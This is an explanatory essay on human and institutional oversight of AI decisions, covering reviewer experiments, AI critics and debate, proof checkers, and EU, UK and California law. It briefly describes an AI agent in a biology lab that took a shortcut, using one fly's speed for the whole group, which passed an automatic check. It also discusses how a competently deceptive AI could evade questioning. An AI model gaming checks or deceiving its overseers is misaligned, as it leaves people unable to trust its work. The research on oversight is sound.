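Shared blind spots are another reason for caution. If a hundred caseworkers each misunderstand some rule, their mistakes are scattered, but an AI that misunderstands a rule makes the same mistake in all 2,000 cases a day. A second AI brought in to check it may have learned the same misunderstanding. This is a better reason to compare decisions across many claimants than to let each reviewer overrule the AI.

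People also know facts that the AI doesn't. A claimant may mention at the counter that she received refugee status last week. The clerk then has good reason to reject the AI's refusal of her claim, but instead of overruling it could add the new fact to the file and let the AI decide again. This won't always work. A caseworker who suspects that a relative is pressuring the claimant to withdraw may find it hard to record that suspicion in a form the AI can use properly.

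Deference makes least sense for questions of value. If the rule requires "sufficient proof" of residence, someone has to decide how much proof to demand from people who have lost their papers. An AI can't be more accurate than a caseworker about this until the office has decided what counts as the right answer. The office could set that policy once and let the AI apply it, but people who always defer may become worse at making such choices. Buijsman (2025) examines how AI decision support can affect people's skill in their own field and their capacity to form genuine values about it. Another reason for review, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that someone should be responsible for the decision.

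The fifth claim is easiest to accept when the decision maker's mistakes harm someone else. A hospital may reasonably stop a doctor from overruling a machine that has proved more accurate, since the doctor's overconfidence harms patients. But a third party that forbids overrides may have its own interests, such as saving on staff. Some managers in Poland's employment service forbade advisers to override the algorithm, which Himmelreich's argument would justify only if the algorithm had proved better than the advisers at sorting job seekers.

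*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, argues that the Act's idea of oversight relies on problematic assumptions about human judgment and access to knowledge. It still describes oversight as a necessary safeguard for AI systems that interact directly with people.

### AI critics and debate

If people can't check a strong AI unaided, another AI might help them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge reliably check a stronger system. One method is an AI critic, which reports faults in another AI's work to the reviewer. Another is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Debate can work only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

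A critic could be especially useful against omissions, which reviewers are worst at finding. If a critic writes "the rule also covers refugees", the reviewer can look that up. But a critic can also raise false alarms. When Park and colleagues told a model to look for omissions, it objected to half of the sound explanations. A reviewer who acts on such objections without checking them has a higher false override rate, which becomes more damaging as the AI improves.

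Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple help of this kind lets people do better than the AI they are checking. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned an AI that was right on three out of four questions, then answered again. Half also read the AI's arguments for both answers before they began.

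| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the AI | 55% |
| People after consulting the AI | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

Reading both sides helped people when the AI was wrong, though this result comes from an unplanned analysis. It did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and people still did no better than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers, even though the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

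More time and access to the web didn't solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing an answer from GPT-4 that was right three times out of four. Half also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

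A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging. People who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in work presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. Their advantage came partly from knowledge that the model lacked, and it shrinks as models learn more. A successful test with today's AI could therefore be a poor guide to how well the same method will work with the next one.

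Some people did find errors by questioning the AI. In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which the AI's initial answer was wrong and the person's final answer was right. In 20, the AI changed to the right answer itself and did not clearly contradict itself later. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. This takes skill, but it works only when the AI contradicts itself, so it would not expose an AI that has a consistent false belief or deceives competently.

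The form of the AI's help also matters. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people following the AI more often when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong.

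Researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts that the AI was unsure about. This helped with long texts but failed completely at detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who relies on an AI to choose what to check can miss the most important question.

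### Proof checkers

Proof checkers offer a stronger kind of help. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It catches every invalid step and never rejects a valid one. Because it makes no false overrides, there is no break-even point, and checking stays useful however rare errors become.

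In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shape of spaces (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It proved the main result in Lean, a widely used proof checker, so nobody has to read every step to know that the proof is valid.

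People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A sphere is exotic if it can't be matched smoothly with the ordinary sphere. If the formal definition instead required only that some matching isn't smooth, the ordinary sphere would count as exotic, because it can be matched with itself in a crumpled way. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this, but the theorem would be worthless because it answers the wrong question, as the benefits decision did.

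Reviewers of a machine-checked proof need to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions, which may be a few pages instead of hundreds. The proof checker therefore greatly reduces the expert's work, but experts still need to know enough mathematics to notice a wrong definition.

Some decisions about people could work similarly. The benefits office could write its rule on residence and refugee status as a small program. The AI would extract the facts from letters and documents, and the program would apply the rule to them. The program would never omit the refugee half of the rule or cite a circular that doesn't exist. Experienced caseworkers and lawyers could check the program once, with far more care than anyone can spend on each of 2,000 daily decisions. But any mistake they missed would affect every claimant to whom that part of the rule applied.

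The program could not check whether the facts were true. If the AI misread the arrival date, the program's logic would be correct but its refusal would be wrong. If the claimant had applied for her brother, the program would correctly answer a question about her instead of him. Reviewers would still have to compare the extracted facts with the file. This suits people better than judging a fluent explanation, because the file gives them the right date to check against.

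Programs of this kind can only handle cases their rules cover. No one can code "sufficient proof" of residence until someone decides whether a landlord's letter is enough, and even then a caseworker may meet a claimant whose landlord refuses to write one. A doctor reading a scan has no such rule to start from, because no list of conditions settles whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

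## What the law asks of a reviewer, and what institutions can do instead

When no program can settle a decision, someone has to judge it, and the law often requires a person to take part. Rules in the EU, the UK and California differ in what this person must know and be able to change. None sets a minimum review time.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that sorts job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The duties bind the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, rather than the reviewer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver a system that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

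- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must suspend use of the system if there is reason to think it may present a risk, as the Act defines one, even when used as instructed.

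A legal duty concerning automation bias is hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a provider has included a warning but can hardly check whether a tired reviewer stayed aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and context that cause the bias. The experiments on reviewers support this criticism, since workload and pay also affect how carefully people check, and the deployer controls both.

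The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and they err independently, a quarter get through. But a match fails if either person rejects it, so if each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject almost 10%. The two people look at the same pictures, so their mistakes probably overlap and the gain is smaller. Police and border authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

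None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes meant to lighten the regulatory burden (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

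If an organisation puts a system into service before the new date, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits office could therefore run its present AI for more than three years without meeting the oversight duties, and a private employer that never significantly changed its hiring system's design could avoid them indefinitely. The regulation also softened a separate duty that covers all AI systems, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

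### The GDPR and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

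LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, points out that human review therefore has two roles, helping to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and serving as a safeguard the law may require. The first role gives organisations an incentive to add a person to every decision so that they can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, and the cheapest person to add is one who only clicks "approve".

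The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

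The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so organisations must respect it even if nobody complains.

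SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. If the same reasoning applies within one organisation, the benefits office can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the AI recommends. But the court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it. Careful clerks would nearly always agree with an accurate AI, so an office using one would need evidence beyond how often they agree to show that its clerks actually decide, such as notes on what they checked.

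The Commission also proposed weakening Article 22. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft compromise among member states dropped that change.

### The UK and California

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

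The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The legal charity Public Law Project opposed the change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, arguing that people would lose the right to meaningful human involvement in any decision that doesn't use sensitive data.

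The Act does not define "meaningful". Decision makers must consider, among other things, how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers may settle by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular cases. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, interprets the current law as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

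The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The clerk who approves 500 decisions a day without the files has that opportunity each time, so the clerk's review would pass this test, though it would probably fail the one for everyone else.

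Employers don't always meet the higher standard. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO worked with over 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

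California's privacy agency defined human involvement more precisely in regulations it completed in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending, housing or hiring, must comply from January 2027. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A reviewer who looks only at the AI's conclusion fails this test if the file contains other relevant information.

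### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Skill | Time | Authority | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, understanding of the system's limits | No minimum, though "necessary support" could cover it | Power to override the output and stop the system | Oversight must be able to be effective, but the Act sets no measure |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Implied, since people may contest the decision | Organisations must be able to show that they comply, but not that reviewers catch errors |
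| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | None |
| California's regulations | Ability to interpret and use the output | No minimum, but enough to analyse other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | None |

An organisation could satisfy all four rules with a trained reviewer who has full authority, even if nobody has measured what share of the AI's errors that reviewer catches. This is a serious gap, because trained people with authority often miss errors, and some reviewers make a good AI's decisions worse.

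Time is the other gap. Cigna's doctors had medical qualifications and the power to approve payment, but according to ProPublica they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors.

If the process only matched codes, as Cigna says, the doctor had nothing to judge. If ProPublica is right, the doctor had a decision to make but no time to consider it. Either way, the signature did little to protect patients, and a rule that covered only the reviewer's qualifications and authority would not have revealed this.

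### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a US researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. He starts by pointing out that policymakers assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its errors. This describes the AI Act fairly well, since Article 14 lists what a system must enable overseers to do, on the assumption that they will then be able to do it.

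Green then argues that people can't perform this role reliably. The experiments on reviewers largely support this, but "can't" is too strong as a general claim. Reviewers catch many contradictions but few omissions, and they do better when they have the facts in front of them. This part of the objection would therefore apply less to a requirement to give every reviewer the case file than to a requirement to remain aware of automation bias.

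Green concludes from this that the requirements legitimise faulty systems. An agency that should have had to show that its algorithm was fit for use can point to the person who checks it. This claim is harder to establish, because it concerns what agencies would have done without the requirement. The ICO's findings show that employers use tools without effective oversight, but not that the law encouraged them to buy the tools. A study could compare similar agencies with and without an oversight requirement to see which adopt unreliable systems more often.

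The objection is also stronger against Article 22 of the GDPR than against the AI Act. Under the AI Act, oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after a provider has met other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so having a reviewer does not excuse a poor system. Under Article 22, adding a reviewer can remove a decision from the rule altogether. Claimants then lose the right to contest the decision under that article, so a reviewer who catches no errors may leave them worse off.

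Finally, Green argues that requiring oversight shifts blame from the people who chose and built the system to the person who checks it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

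Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply the idea to AI agents. They quote OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which assures users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the user is easy to blame because they had the button.

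Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame they take, so not all of them are crumple zones. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while the company faced no criminal charges. The driver had been watching a television show, so she bore some responsibility. But Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a car that nearly always drove itself, and convicting the driver leaves that design unexamined.

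### Someone to appeal to

Green judges oversight by the errors it prevents. A defender of human review can reply that reviewers are useful even if they catch few errors, because people affected by a decision need someone who will listen to them and answer for the outcome. OQ had no one who did either. The agency knew how it had calculated her score but denied having made the decision, and the lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score.

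A claimant can also tell a person things the AI never asked about. The file had led the AI to a consistent but wrong refusal in the case of the woman who applied for her brother, but she could have cleared up the mistake in one conversation. The reviewer would have needed permission to listen and act, but no skill in finding errors.

This reply supports giving people access to someone who can change a decision, but it doesn't require a person to review every decision before it takes effect. Suppose the benefits office's AI refuses 1,000 claims a day and is wrong about 100 of them. If a third of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 5% of the others do, the office receives 78 appeals a day, of which 33 (42%) are justified. At 40 minutes each, the appeals would occupy eight people, and the refusals they review would be about four times as likely to be wrong as the average refusal.

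The other 67 wrongly refused claimants get nothing. People who can't read the letter, or are too worn out to argue with an office, are less likely to appeal and may need the money most. Wrong approvals don't produce appeals either. Appeals therefore can't replace reviews, though they show where reviews have failed.

Someone has to answer for an AI system's decisions, but it need not be the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are responsible only for what they could know about and control. A manager who chose the AI, set the quota and can withdraw the system fits that description better than the clerk who approves its refusals. But a reviewer who has the file, enough time and real authority can fairly be held responsible for a single decision.

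### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight into at least three layers, with individual reviewers as only one part. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people monitor results and change the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that a developer retrain the AI.

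In the benefits office, the caseworkers who review refusals are the real-time layer. An analyst who notices that the AI rejects landlords' letters inconsistently, and gets it fixed, works in the systemic layer. So does the person who decides how many minutes a review may take. A compliance officer checks whether the office gives claimants the explanations the law requires.

Passi and Singh explain why the people who build and deploy a system have to do much of this work. They hold that overseers need to understand the system, observe what it does, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. Builders tend to provide the ability to intervene, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

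Passi and Singh observed the problem in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

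A reviewer who checked only the answer would have been right to accept it, but the method was faulty and could have given a wrong result with another set of flies. Reading every record is rarely practical, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce a one-line answer to a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages at a normal speed would take half an hour.

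Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and show the information that matters for the task rather than everything. Organisations that use agents should secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt a system. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt the agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat its work. Staff should have time for this as part of their jobs. The recommendations draw mainly on interviews and fieldwork, and Passi and Singh have not tested whether following the recommendations helps organisations catch more errors.

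### What a lone reviewer cannot supply

An office can establish whether review works, as an individual reviewer can't, by testing it before the system goes live. Suppose the office mixes 100 wrong and 500 correct decisions with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work over several weeks, and makes sure that none of them takes effect. If reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct decisions, the test will estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points and the false override rate to within about one. At five minutes per case, the 600 reviews take 50 hours. The office can then combine these rates with an estimate of the AI's error rate to work out whether review will reduce errors.

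The office can check whether the AI stays accurate by auditing a random sample of its decisions. An auditor who decides 400 cases a month from scratch, at 21 minutes each, would need 140 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If 20 of the AI's decisions turn out to be wrong, its error rate is about 5%, give or take two points. The audit corrects only those 20 errors out of perhaps 2,000 that month, so it doesn't replace review. But unlike a reviewer's list of corrections, it reveals errors that reviewers missed.

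Some errors become visible only across many cases. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case sees 84 a day. If one claimant in 20 is a refugee, about four of those cases are from refugees. If the AI refuses 30% of them when it should refuse 10%, the reviewer sees about one refused refugee a day instead of one every two or three days, and is unlikely to notice. Over a month the whole office handles 40,000 cases, including 2,000 from refugees, and an analyst would find 600 refusals among them instead of 200. A difference that large could still have an innocent explanation, but the office would know which files to read.

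Reviewers can override individual decisions but usually can't withdraw the system. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, and it requires deployers to suspend one that may present a risk in the Act's sense. To stop a system, an institution needs another way to decide cases. If the benefits office has cut its staff from 100 caseworkers to 24 reviewers, they could decide only 480 of the 2,000 daily cases by hand. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the AI even when the audits look bad. Keeping enough people who can decide cases by hand therefore helps make withdrawal possible, and it also keeps reviewers in practice.

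Reviewers also should not decide whether an office uses AI for these decisions at all. The post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* outlines Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Institutions would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, and a democratic body would then review and approve its use. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone depends on its decisions.

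Institutions can fail in the same way as reviewers. An auditor can sign a report unread, and a legislature can approve a system it doesn't understand. Under the Robodebt scheme, the pressure to put volume ahead of accuracy came from management, so an internal audit that answered to the same managers might have changed little. Outside bodies, such as courts and regulators, are a partial remedy. SCHUFA's customers had no evident reason to object to the scores, and it took a claimant, a regulator she sued and two courts to establish that Article 22 could apply.

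Institutional oversight also cannot prevent harm to a particular person today. If an AI wrongly refuses someone's claim in October, an audit in November comes too late to help with October's rent. Where a single error does serious and irreversible damage, there is still a strong case for a reviewer who has the file and enough time to read it, whatever other safeguards are in place.

### A call for human control

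Governments have begun to make the same demand internationally. In a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

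The call does not define control. It could mean that people approve each important action, can shut a system down, or decide which systems companies may build. Someone can have any one of these powers without the others. The clerk who approves 500 decisions a day has the first, at least on paper, but that would do little to reassure people worried about AI that improves itself.

The Act of 2025 already allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement in decisions about individuals counts as meaningful, so the government does not need to wait for an international agreement. Ministers could use that power to require that a reviewer has the file and the time to read it.
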